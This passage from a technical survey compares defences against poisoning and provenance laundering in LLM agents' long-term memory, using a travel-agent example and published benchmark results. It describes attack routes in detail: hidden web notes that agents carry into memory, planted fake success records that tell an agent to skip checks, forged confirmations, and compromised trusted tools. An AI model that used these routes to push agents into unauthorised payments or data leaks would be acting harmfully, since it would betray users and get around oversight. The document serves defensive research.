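False alarms are a bigger concern than the workshop abstract suggests. Deshmukh and Das report a false-alarm rate of at most about 8.2% in the abstract, but the average in the presentation slides is 9.6%, and 23 of the 48 configurations exceeded 10%.

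Ordinary use of an agent might trigger more false alarms. If Priya plans a trip in one chat and the agent saves four of her preferences within a few minutes, a later search could retrieve all four. The time and context measures would then be 1 and the writer measure 0.75, all higher than in the attack example. MemShield would be safer if it checked only untrusted entries. It should also run before the quota, which would remove much of the repetition it detects.

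#### Making identities costly

A cap per writer works better if new identities are hard to obtain, as employer-verified accounts are and web domains are not. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in web browsers, where many fake domains could use up a shared privacy budget. Its system ties quotas to genuine user actions, so the damage grows with what users do rather than with the number of domains an attacker registers.

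An agent's memory could apply this idea by letting each of Priya's requests add entries from only a few new websites. An attacker with a hundred domains would then need many requests to get entries from all of them into memory. The agent would also learn more slowly from legitimate websites, so this limit would be better suited to an assistant that answers routine questions than to one that does wide research.

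## How untrusted content comes to look like the agent's own record

Quotas, source caps and ranking penalties all rely on an entry's source label. An attacker can get around them through laundering, without breaking into the memory store. A stranger's text passes through an ordinary process, such as summarization, and then appears to come from a source the agent trusts more.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways untrusted content can enter an agent's trusted memory. The blog's TagusCar recommendation could enter the travel agent's trusted memory in any of these ways.

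The first is the agent's own summary. The agent reads the blog and saves a note that Lisbon trips should include a TagusCar transfer. The note is in the agent's words and doesn't mention the blog.

The second is a trusted tool that repeats outside text. Suppose the company's document search returns a brochure that TagusCar uploaded to a supplier portal. If the memory labels the result by the tool that returned it, the brochure gets the same trust as the company's own files. Nous failed this way in Singh's test when poisoned content came through a trusted tool.

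The third way is false confirmation. Three pages under different names all recommend TagusCar, and a rule that promotes any claim with three sources raises the recommendation's trust level. A retrieval quota limits how many retrieval slots the pages take up but does not prevent the promotion.

Across the eight models Louck tested, the attacker's action went through in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones when the agent had no defence. Laundering therefore did not help the attacker against an undefended agent, but it did help against defences. A filter that scored content stopped every direct attack but left the success rate of laundered attacks unchanged at 68%.

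A defence that followed the links from each entry to its sources did better against false confirmations. In a check on three models, it stopped all of them but let through 78% of the summary attacks and 74% of the tool attacks. A stricter version, which refused any entry with an unclear source, stopped the summary attacks too. It still let through 74% of the tool attacks, because the link led to a tool that really was trusted, and it blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Louck built these comparison defences to represent other people's designs and was testing a rival design, so the figures are better evidence about the attack routes than about any product.

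### One web page, two memories

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, a preprint from July 2026, focuses on the first route. Its experiments span two tasks. In the first, an agent reads outside text and a language model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves that memory and may take an action the user never requested.

The researchers gave the memory-writing model one of two prompts. In the ordinary prompt, they asked for a helpful memory and did not mention sources. In the other, they asked the model to include readable cues about where the information came from. Neither prompt identified which text was hostile.

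In one published case, the agent opened a web page with a hidden note from a seller. The note named a workflow and told the agent to resume it in later tasks on the same subject. The workflow posted a review on a test website. The table shows what remained after the agent wrote its memory.

| Information at the start | After an ordinary summary | In the protected record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the task | Kept | Kept |
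| Name of the workflow | Kept | Kept |
| Outside page as the source | Lost | Kept in a separate field |
| History of how the entry was made | Lost | Kept in a separate field |
| Apparent standing | Looks like the user's own history | External |

The agent later posted the review when it used the ordinary memory, but not when it used the protected record. The ordinary summary had kept everything needed to post the review but dropped the one detail that counted against posting it.

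Six openly available models wrote memories for the experiments. On scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, 96% to 100% of the hostile cases produced a memory that presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 49% of those cases. Memory can therefore contain many mislabelled entries even when few attacks succeed, and those entries might do harm when another task or model uses them. The six models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may keep track of sources better.

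### Why the platform's record decides

The preprint's defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), stores six fields for each entry: its content, source, trust level, change history, risk labels, and whether it derives from outside text. The language model writes only the content, and ordinary software fills in the other fields based on the channel the text arrived through and recorded events, such as a user pressing a confirmation button.

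This division matters because the model has just read the attacker's text and may repeat it in whatever it writes. If a web page says that the user has confirmed a payment, the model can mistake this for fact and repeat it in a summary. Under PPMF, the repeated claim has no effect unless the platform has its own record of the confirmation.

The trust levels run, from lowest to highest, through unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim *q* in a memory may have no more authority than its least trusted supporting observation *o*:

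authority(*q*) ≤ min {authority(*o*) : *o* supports *q*}

The rule applies to each claim separately because a summary often mixes sources. Suppose the travel agent notes that Priya lands in Lisbon at 14:00 and that the transfer deposit goes to a certain account. The booking tool supplied the time and a blog supplied the account number. A single label for the whole note would give either too little trust to the arrival time or too much to the account number. PPMF gives the arrival time the booking tool's trust level and the account number the blog's.

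Taking the minimum also covers the other two routes. Ten outside pages that agree still have only external authority, and a trusted tool's output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs.

Before the agent acts, a gate compares this authority with the risk of the action. External text is enough for a search. Opening a saved site or continuing a workflow requires user history. Sending a message, deleting a file, paying or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation. If the agent proposes the €400 transfer, the software looks for entries that mention the same account. It finds the blog's entry and blocks the transfer until Priya confirms that account. Her earlier confirmation of a hotel does not count because it concerned a different target. If the software cannot determine which entries support the action, it uses the lowest trust level among all the entries retrieved.

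Taking the minimum could let an outsider block useful steps by repeating true information. Priya's history may be enough for the agent to open an airline's website. If an outside page then plants an entry about the same website, the lowest level among the matching entries falls to external, and the gate blocks the step until Priya confirms it. This drawback follows from the published rule, although the researchers report no test of it.

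### Cues, filters and the gate compared

The researchers tested parts of the system separately. The table gives results for 30 hostile and 12 legitimate cases, with memories written by two of the models. The blocking rates were the same for both models.

| Protection | Attack success, Qwen2.5 3B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 100% | Not given |
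| Readable source cues alone | 96.7% | 100% | Not given |
| Content filter | 26.7% | 30.0% | 50% |
| Action gate alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Full PPMF | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Readable cues did not help on their own because nothing forced the agent to act on them. The content filter blocked entries that contained web addresses or words about payments, deletions and similar actions, but legitimate entries also contain these. A second filter looked for familiar prompt-injection phrases. When a larger Qwen model wrote the memories, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time with or without this filter, because the summaries no longer contained such phrases.

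Used alone, the gate stopped every attack because it blocked every action. It had no reliable record of who had confirmed what, so legitimate actions looked as unsupported as hostile ones.

Some text filters did well in some tests. A filter that looked for confirmation wording let through 3.3% of a second set of 30 attacks, which were designed to evade filters, and blocked no legitimate actions. On the first set, the same filter let through 40% of attacks and blocked every legitimate action. An operator who had tested it only on the second set would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

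Another variant matched full PPMF, which slightly weakens the case for the full system. When the memories contained source cues and a filter checked them before the agent acted, attack success and wrongful blocking were both 0%. Adding a source filter after an ordinary summary changed nothing, because the summary had already removed the source. These results clearly show that the source has to survive the summary, which agrees with Louck's proof, for a small formal model of memory, that the origin must be recorded when an entry is written. The argument for keeping the source in protected fields depends more on the risk of forgery. When a language model inferred the source from the text of memories based on AgentDojo runs, a permissive setting let through 98.4% of attacks and a strict one blocked every legitimate action.

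PPMF's perfect scores partly follow from how the researchers built the tests. Every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation and no hostile action did, so a gate that reads the confirmation field was bound to separate them. The tests with damaged records are more informative.

| Fault introduced | Attack success | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing from 20% of records | 0% | 81.4% |
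| Confirmation forged on 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk understated on 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

PPMF refuses an action when a field is missing, but it can allow an attack when a field is false. Retrieving too few entries can also keep the agent from completing legitimate actions. When the researchers added 20 irrelevant memories and retrieved ten entries, the agent completed only 79.4% of legitimate actions, because the entry with the confirmation was often not among the ten. Retrieving 20 entries raised this to 99.0%. A retrieval quota would therefore need to leave room for confirmations, or the gate would need to look them up separately.

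The preprint does not compare PPMF directly with earlier systems that track the flow of untrusted data, such as CaMeL and Fides. It also leaves open how quickly users would tire of confirming actions.

### Imitating a success that never happened

Laundering can also affect planning when the disguised content is a record of a completed task. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted such records in the memory of DataInterpreter, a GPT-4o-based data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT.

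DataInterpreter saves each successful task as a pair made up of the request and the steps that fulfilled it. When a similar request arrives, it retrieves old pairs and gives them to the model as examples. In the travel agent's memory, a planted example might describe a smooth Lisbon booking in which the agent paid a deposit before asking for approval. The example only describes a procedure that supposedly worked, without ordering the agent to skip approval.

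The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking project document containing code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store of 100 harmless records and 10 unsafe ones. The unsafe records recommend shortcuts such as skipping checks or uploading data to an outside address. They are tagged as validated and safe, though no one has validated them and the agent has never performed the tasks they record.

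Srivastava and He then made 12 ordinary requests. The agent searched by keywords and by embeddings, took up to three records from each search, and combined them, so a planted record needed to rank highly in only one search. Planted records made up 9.1% of the store but 23 of the 48 records retrieved (47.9%).

The 47.9% is a share of retrieved records. *MemoryGraft* claims that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but does not report how often it then did something unsafe. Louck later rebuilt the attack as test scenarios, in which undefended agents took the attacker's action in 41% of runs across eight models. This makes imitation a realistic concern, but the 41% applies to Louck's scenarios, not to DataInterpreter.

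The sample is also small, and the researchers wrote both the planted records and the test requests. The attack assumes an agent that runs code it finds in documents. Someone who can run code on the agent's machine may have quicker ways to do harm, although a planted record remains after the code has finished.

#### Two proposed defences

Srivastava and He propose two defences but have not tested them. In the first, the agent signs a record with a secret key only after it has completed the task and the environment has validated the result, and retrieval ignores unsigned records. This should stop the attack they carried out, as long as the attacker's code cannot reach the key.

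As with a signed plan, the signature would not help if the agent had skipped a check during a real task because of a hostile guide. If the task still passed validation, the agent would sign the bad procedure itself.

The second defence lowers the ranking of risky records:

score = *α* · similarity − *β* · risk

*α* and *β* are weights, and risk is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the recorded steps are to break the agent's safety rules. A close enough match can outweigh the risk penalty, as it can the trust term in Aegis, so the proposal also drops any record above a fixed risk threshold, however similar it is. That depends on recognising an unsafe step from its description, which is hard when the same step is harmless in one task and dangerous in another. For example, skipping a format check may be fine for a quick look at a spreadsheet but a serious mistake before a payroll run.

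### Withdrawn entries that still guide the agent

An entry from a fully trustworthy source can also keep guiding the agent after it no longer applies. For example, the agent might still use an €800 approval limit that the travel company has since replaced with €500. Many memory systems mark such an entry as invalid and keep it for audits.

In the September preprint *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether that mark has any effect. They loaded five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. They used nine scenarios and nine models, for 81 combinations. In the first test, they wrote both policies directly into the store and marked the old one as invalid, using the system's own marker if it had one. Zep's interface does not allow this, so Zep appears only in a second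 test.

| System and setting | Withdrawn policy returned |
|---|---|
| Graphiti, default | 81 of 81 |
| mem0, default filter switched off | 81 of 81 |
| mem0, default | 0 of 81 |
| langmem and cognee, default | 0 of 81 |

On Graphiti and the altered mem0, the old policy also ranked above its replacement every time. The model received only the text of the two policies, without the mark, so nothing in its input showed which was in force. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of these trials. Filtering out marked entries before retrieval reduced this to 0 in 1,620 trials, but an instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%.

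Shen and colleagues state in their preprint's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default. That is too strong for the first test, where mem0's default filter worked, but the second test supports it better. They gave each system plain text explaining that one policy had replaced another, and left the system to work out the consequences. Zep marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and the other three systems in none. Zep did not expose the mark to applications, so developers could not filter by it.

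#### When the agent writes down its decision

The filter worked perfectly only while the agent wrote nothing to memory. In a further experiment on Graphiti, an agent that had followed the withdrawn policy saved its decision as a new memory entry. The entry was not marked invalid, so the filter let it through.

When the researchers stored the decision as an explicit record, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs with the filter on. Two steps later, the rate was 83.1%. When they passed the decision through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, which discarded most such notes, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

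In this case, laundering happened without an attacker, because a policy the company had withdrawn came back as the agent's current experience. A link from the decision to the policy behind it would have let software withdraw both together. Similarly, deleting harmful skills worked better when the skills derived from them were also deleted.

The same store can also produce false confirmation. Shen and colleagues separately asked a second agent which action the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely and saved its decision, the second agreed with the unsafe action in 96.3% of cases. Without the saved decision, it agreed in 81.7%. Both agents were reading the same withdrawn policy, so even without the saved decision, their agreement was poor evidence that the action was right.

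### What "agent-written" can establish

A reliable "agent-written" label establishes who composed the words, not where the content came from.

It does not establish truth either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a memory to which an agent repeatedly added its own answers. In the main test, the memory began with ten records about an invented fact, nine of them false. The agent then ran for 150 steps without outside interference, each time reading eight records, answering a question and saving the answer.

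Each of the agent's answers became evidence for the next. About 79% of 220 runs with five models ended with a mostly false store. In two runs of the same model, the agent began by reading eight records, seven of them false. It answered correctly in one run, which ended with 6.9% false records, and repeated the falsehood in the other, which ended with 99.4%.

A rule that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority made the problem worse when most records were false, because it rejected the corrections. Source marks changed the outcome only when they correlated with truth. Marking a record as the agent's own did not provide that correlation, because the agent's answers were only as good as the records it had read. The 79% is weak evidence of how often deployed memories fail, because the starting conditions were extreme and the agent read records at random. The results changed considerably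 when it retrieved records by embedding search instead.

Discounting everything an agent writes would still be wasteful. The travel agent's note that the direct flight to Lisbon was full, and that a connection through Madrid worked, contains information that Priya and the operator may not have recorded. Without such notes, an agent would repeat its failed searches on every trip. Srivastava and He describe this kind of learning as a main purpose of agent memory but do not measure how much worse an agent performs without it.

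PPMF gives some evidence that an agent can keep using its notes without letting them authorise risky actions. In 150 low-risk cases, the agent could recall information, continue a saved workflow or reuse a preference without extra confirmation. In 50 other cases, where a risky action lacked support, the agent could proceed after one confirmation. The test measured only whether the gate interfered with the agent's work, not whether the memories led to better plans.

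The agent could therefore use the Madrid note to find a possible route for the next trip while it checks current flights. The note is good evidence that the direct flight was full that day if it links to the booking system's reply. If it links only to a blog, it is no more reliable than the blog, no matter who wrote the summary.

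## Permission to act tied to the origin of a memory: the TMA-NM design

PPMF limits each claim to the trust level of its weakest source. Such rules come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. Under this approach, software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before the data can cause harm.

Integrity labels show how far data can be trusted, and combined data takes the lowest level among its parts. Confidentiality labels show who may read the data. If Priya and her manager may read one file, and her manager and an accountant may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

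CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, applies these labels to an agent's work on a single task. It divides the work between two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Suppose Priya asks the agent to email a hotel's address to her partner. One model sees only her request and writes a short program that fetches the hotel's page, extracts the address and sends it. The other model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before sending the email. Hostile text on the page could change the extracted address, but it couldn't add a payment to the program.

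Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. The software stores untrusted tool results in variables, so the planning model receives only a variable's name. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model without tools can process them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which makes it very hard to pass on a hostile instruction.

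On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the software enforced rules based on labels. The rules also blocked legitimate work. The ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, because reading one untrusted file lowered the label of everything that followed. Fides completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with the rules on.

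Neither CaMeL nor Fides fully specifies what happens to labels in long-term memory. CaMeL checks tool arguments only within one run, as Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawMMU*. The published Fides algorithm labels stored data, so the labels could in principle last between sessions, but AgentDojo does not test that.

### From origin to permission

TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable) is Louck's design for memory that lasts between sessions. When the agent saves an entry, trusted software outside the model, called the monitor, records the entry's origin. This origin determines the permission to act on the entry. The monitor identifies it by the channel through which the text arrived and ignores any statements in the text about itself.

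| Origin | Permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted outside source | None | An account number from a web page |
| Agent | Inform | A note that the direct flight was full |
| Trusted tool | Act | A reservation from the airline's booking system |
| User | Act | Priya's request for a flight to Lisbon |

An entry marked "None" cannot supply the important value in a consequential action, such as a payee, a new setting or the recipient of a file. The agent can still see the entry and may mention it in an answer along with its source.

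An entry made from several others inherits the lowest trust level among them, so an agent's summary of a web page stays untrusted. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the operator has listed the tool as authoritative and the agent has given it no untrusted input.

An untrusted value can gain permission if at least two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user approves one specific action that uses it. The monitor writes every decision to a log in which each record contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record before it. If someone alters an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The log helps an investigator find tampering but does not block any action.

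### One invoice, three outcomes

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor follows these steps.

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account.
2. Look for retrieved untrusted entries that supply this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, raise the authority of those entries and allow the action.
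4. If the user has approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose the agent read a web page that gave an account number for TagusCar and saved the number in a summary. In September, Priya asks the agent to pay a €400 invoice from TagusCar. The agent retrieves the summary and proposes a payment to that account.

If nothing else supports the account number, the monitor refuses. The agent wrote the summary, but the summary inherited the web page's label, so step 2 finds it. Ten more pages with the same number would make no difference, because step 3 counts only trusted sources. The agent can then ask Priya for approval.

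Now suppose the company's supplier register and the bank's account-checking service both list the account as TagusCar's. They have separate administrators and do not copy from each other, so they count as two sources. The monitor allows the payment without asking Priya.

If only the supplier register lists the account, Priya can still approve the payment. Her approval names the tool, the account and the amount, so it no longer matches if the account or amount changes before the payment goes out. It also contains a timestamp, and a single-use code that prevents it from authorising a second payment.

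#### What the five steps leave out

The two registers confirm who owns the account, but not that the company owes €400. If an attacker planted an order to pay a genuine supplier for work it never did, the published steps would allow the payment.

Step 2 also leaves a gap by allowing an action when no untrusted entry supplies the value, so it would accept an account number that the model invented. That conflicts with the table, which lets agent-written text inform an action but not authorize it. A diagram in Louck's preprint gives a stricter rule, which requires the value to come from a trusted source or have independent support. The code may follow that rule. ClawMMU, which Hu and colleagues have designed but not yet implemented, would give any value without a traceable source the lowest trust level and refuse the payment.

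Step 3 also raises the authority of whole entries. If the summary contained the correct account number and a false one for another supplier, support for the correct number could raise the authority of both. PPMF avoids this by giving each claim its own level.

### Three theorems about a small memory

Louck proves three results about one security rule: an untrusted entry must not authorise a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support the entry or the user has approved the action. The results apply to a simplified memory with three slots for entries, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two supporting sources. TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach, checked them.

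One theorem covers defences that judge an entry by its content, or by links to its sources that software works out from the content. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defence *D* gives to an entry *x*, and let *τ* be a laundering step, such as a summary. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

so that laundering alone raises the entry's authority. The theorem states that every defence of this kind is malleable and can break the security rule. TLC found a short example in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. A system whose software records source links independently of the content is outside the theorem, and Louck would count such a system as a version of TMA-NM.

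According to another theorem, a system must record each memory's origin at the time of writing to satisfy the rule. The evidence is that TMA-NM breaks the rule when this feature is off, which shows only that TMA-NM needs it. A system that asked Priya to approve every consequential action would satisfy the rule without recording any origins, though she would soon tire of the requests.

The remaining theorem states that TMA-NM is sufficient, because none of the 3,270 reachable states breaks the rule. To extend this beyond three slots and two sessions, Louck used induction. TLC started from every state that satisfies a set of conditions, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks those conditions. A written argument explains why the result holds for any number of slots and sessions. No program has checked that argument, and Louck leaves a full machine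 proof to future work.

#### Why better text analysis does not remove the limit

A more general result puts a number on how little a check can learn from text alone. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) consider software that reads a record and decides whether to permit an action that uses a value in it, such as an account number. If *p*L is the probability that it permits the action when the record is legitimate, and *p*A the probability when an attacker wrote the record, then

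*p*L − *p*A ≤ TV(*P*L, *P*A)

*P*L and *P*A are the probability distributions of the text the software reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different they are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a check that accepts 95% of legitimate account numbers must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine invoices perfectly, the distance is 0 and the check accepts forged account numbers as often as legitimate ones.

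Origin labels do not solve this problem when both records come from the same kind of source. A genuine page about TagusCar and a forged one both reach the agent through its web reader, so TMA-NM gives neither permission to act. The information that tells them apart has to come from the supplier register, the bank or Priya.

### The benchmark

Louck's benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, covers 12 fields, including travel, payroll and healthcare, and actions such as making payments, buying things, changing settings and sending data. The main study compared five defences on eight models, among them GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each defence, every model faced 24 direct attacks and 24 attacks through each of the three laundering routes, or 192 attacks per route across the eight models. The table gives percentages.

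| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, no trusted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Links to sources | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

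The "up to 68%" in the preprint's abstract is an average over the three routes and equals the rate without any defence.

The fourth row is meant to represent CaMeL and Fides, but it provides little evidence about either. The comparison defence assumes that memory is clean and trusts every retrieved entry, so poisoned entries were bound to get through. As Jiang, Bai and colleagues point out in *PerMIT* (2026), the result does not show that every deployment of CaMeL or Fides would fail in this way.

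In a separate test, three models each rated entries for signs of malice from 0 to 100, and Louck varied the score at which the software blocked an action. No setting stopped every laundered attack without blocking all the legitimate actions too. When every legitimate action went through, 25.9% of the attacks also got through. This is expected given the limit on text-only checks, because a laundered entry reads much like a legitimate one.

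### How much of the 0% follows from correct labels

The monitor refuses any action whose important value comes from an untrusted entry, unless the value has support or approval. In the main study, the attacker's values all came from entries that the monitor had correctly labelled untrusted, and the attacker never obtained two trusted endorsements, so only faulty code could have let an attack through. The sufficiency theorem is similar, since Louck notes in the proof that the condition for acting is the security rule itself.

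TMA-NM also stopped every attack in 4,032 runs with blatant, disguised and specially adapted triggers, whereas 31.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Some of the adapted attacks claimed in their own text that the finance department had verified them, but the monitor ignored these claims. Because these runs used correct labels, the larger sample adds little evidence about the main uncertainty, which is how often real labels would be wrong.

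The experiments show more about what each part of the design does. When Louck turned off origin recording, attack success returned to the undefended level, between 22% and 44% depending on the type of trigger. Without the rule on supporting sources, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor task completion.

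A test with Mem0 shows that the labels can survive in a working memory product. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the monitor kept the origins in its own record. Attacks succeeded in half of the episodes without a defence and in none of 96 with TMA-NM. TMA-NM allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number that the undefended agent completed.

The 100% for legitimate actions applies only when two trusted sources support the value. Otherwise, TMA-NM always asks the user, so the last column shows 0. Louck has not measured how often two such sources exist in practice. A regular supplier may be listed in both the company's register and the bank's records, but a driver Priya has just found in Lisbon probably isn't.

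### When a trusted source is wrong

Louck tested attacks in which the attacker takes over sources that the monitor trusts and uses them to endorse a false value. Attacks never succeeded with one false endorsement, but they succeeded in 67% of cases with two independent ones. Requiring three endorsements stopped those attacks. When two endorsements came from sources under the same administration, attacks succeeded in 67% of cases if the monitor counted them separately and in none if it counted them as one.

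These tests concern compromised sources that endorse an untrusted entry. A compromised source that supplies the account number itself is more dangerous, because its entry already has permission to act. The monitor finds no untrusted entry in step 2, so it allows the payment without counting endorsements. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring a second source for every new payee, whatever the origin, but this would require more approvals.

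A trusted tool can also return hostile text without being compromised, as when the company's document search returns TagusCar's brochure. TMA-NM lowers the label of a tool's output only when the agent passes untrusted text into the tool, and here the agent passes in only Priya's question. The brochure would therefore get permission to act if the operator had listed the search tool as authoritative. Fei and colleagues would set trust for each field, so that the tool could be trusted for a document's date but not for text that someone else wrote.

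### When the label is wrong

TMA-NM assumes that the monitor labels every entry correctly, and widely used software already makes this difficult. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the model's summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. A monitor that inferred origin from the message's role would give the summary, and any web text in it, the user's permission to act.

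The researchers tested the consequences with Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. The user had stated the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one as plain information. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. One of two language models generated Progent's rules. When the models were given the summary, the rules permitted the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with the other, but they never permitted it when the models were given the user's own words.

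The proposed repair gives the agent the summary but gives the permission check only the user's original messages, which software authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. With this repair, no attacker's action went through in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes.

Labels can also go wrong when one agent calls another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which CaMeL protected each agent separately. When one agent put untrusted text into a request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as the user's instruction. The researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this to email job applicants' details to an outside address. On their benchmark, 0.2% of attacks succeeded with separate protection, compared with 12.9% with none. Sending untrusted values through their own channel reduced the success rate to 0%.

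A memory's origin label can be correct even if the saved text misstates the permission. If Priya allows one booking under €300 and the agent saves this as "Priya lets me book flights", the entry permits more than she did. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. TMA-NM would treat the saved sentence as agent-written, so it could inform the agent's decisions but not authorize a booking, unless the monitor misclassified it as Priya's own statement.

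### Finding the entry behind an action

In step 2, the monitor must identify which retrieved entry supplied the payee. This is easy when the account number in the payment call exactly matches a stored one, but harder when the model has reformatted the number or assembled it from several entries. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, describes tracking individual values through a language model as "an open problem".

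In the main study, Louck read the value from the structured tool call and the label from the monitor's record. The 4,032-run study relied on text matching, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Louck prefers attaching the authority to each value as it moves through the software, as CaMeL and Fides do.

A system can avoid the problem by giving every output the lowest trust label of anything the model has read. This is safe but coarse, and the drop in completed banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% suggests how many tasks could fail as a result. Treating untraceable values as untrusted, as ClawMMU would, is less restrictive, but it could block a correct account number only because the model reformatted it.

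Even perfect tracking of values would not control the decision to act. A hostile page could cause the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice, using an account number that Priya typed herself. Hu and colleagues accept this limit for ClawMMU because a label cannot show how the model reached its decision.

### Approvals, answers and shared memory

Frequent requests for approval tire users, and Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate the person who answers them. TMA-NM requests approval less often than a system that checks every payment, but its requests tend to involve new payees, whose account numbers Priya may be unable to judge. Requiring three sources instead of two would send more of these cases to her.

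Each approval works only once, so she may also have to approve the same driver's account on every trip. A standing permission would avoid this. ClawMMU would accept a standing permission, such as an order to pay the rent every month, only if no untrusted text had entered the context in which the agent proposed the payment. An agent that had just read a web page would have to ask for approval again.

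Like other checks on actions, TMA-NM does not prevent false answers, such as one that repeats a planted bag fee of €20. Louck reports that untrusted entries still biased answers at a high rate under every defence in the benchmark, including TMA-NM.

The rule that user-written entries may act is unsafe when several people share a memory. Louck's threat model treats another user's message as untrusted, but the origin field has only one value for "user". If a colleague's entry gets that label in the colleague's own session and the agent retrieves it for Priya, the label gives the entry permission to act for her. The attack on ElizaOS showed the danger of this and why a label has to name the particular user. Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope, and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* does not fully cover memory shared by several customers. ClawMMU labels each entry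 with its owner and the tasks it may be used for, and keeps different owners' entries apart by default.

TMA-NM also gives a single user too much permission to act. It has no separate origin for the operator, so if Priya wrote that her trips need no approval, that entry would have the highest permission available. The company would have to enforce its €800 rule elsewhere.

A source can also prove false or be withdrawn after the agent has used it. According to Hu and colleagues, TMA-NM carries labels through memory but does not revoke entries derived from a source that later proves false. ClawMMU would keep a counter for each source. If Priya reported an invoice as forged, its counter would rise from 0 to 1, and a summary that had recorded the counter as 0 would no longer be valid. This could also have stopped saved decisions from keeping a withdrawn policy in effect in the Graphiti experiment,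 provided each decision recorded the policy behind it.

### PerMIT: hiding untrusted text until someone approves it

PerMIT, from Jiang and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Amazon Web Services, sets stricter rules for what the main model can read. It stores web pages and tool results in memory as untrusted and gives the main model only a reference to them. A separate model without tools can search this material. Before any of it reaches the main model or a sensitive tool, a gate shows a person or another model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and that reviewer accepts or rejects the text.

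| | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted entries | The model can read them, but they cannot supply a consequential value | The model cannot read them without approval |
| Tool results | Trusted if the tool is on the operator's list and received nothing untrusted | Untrusted until approved |
| What an approval covers | One specific action, once | One exact value for one tool, with reuse allowed |

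The approach avoids much of the difficulty of tracing values by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context until someone approves it. Its proofs also go further, covering runs of any length in the core single-user system, and the proof assistant Lean 4 has checked them. They assume correct source labels and an accurate display, and they do not show that an approved value is true.

On the Trojan Hippo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0–10% of cases across four models when the gate accepted everything. None succeeded when a language model decided what to accept. The researchers did not measure how much effort people would spend on the approvals.

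Reusable approvals reduce that effort but record less about the transaction. Once Priya has approved TagusCar's account for the payment tool, the agent may use the account there again, and could combine it with an amount she approved for a different supplier. TMA-NM's single-use approval would not match that payment.

PerMIT would also withhold the €20 bag fee from the main model until someone approved it. But if Priya asked about the fee because she doesn't know it, she has little basis for approving or rejecting the figure on the screen.
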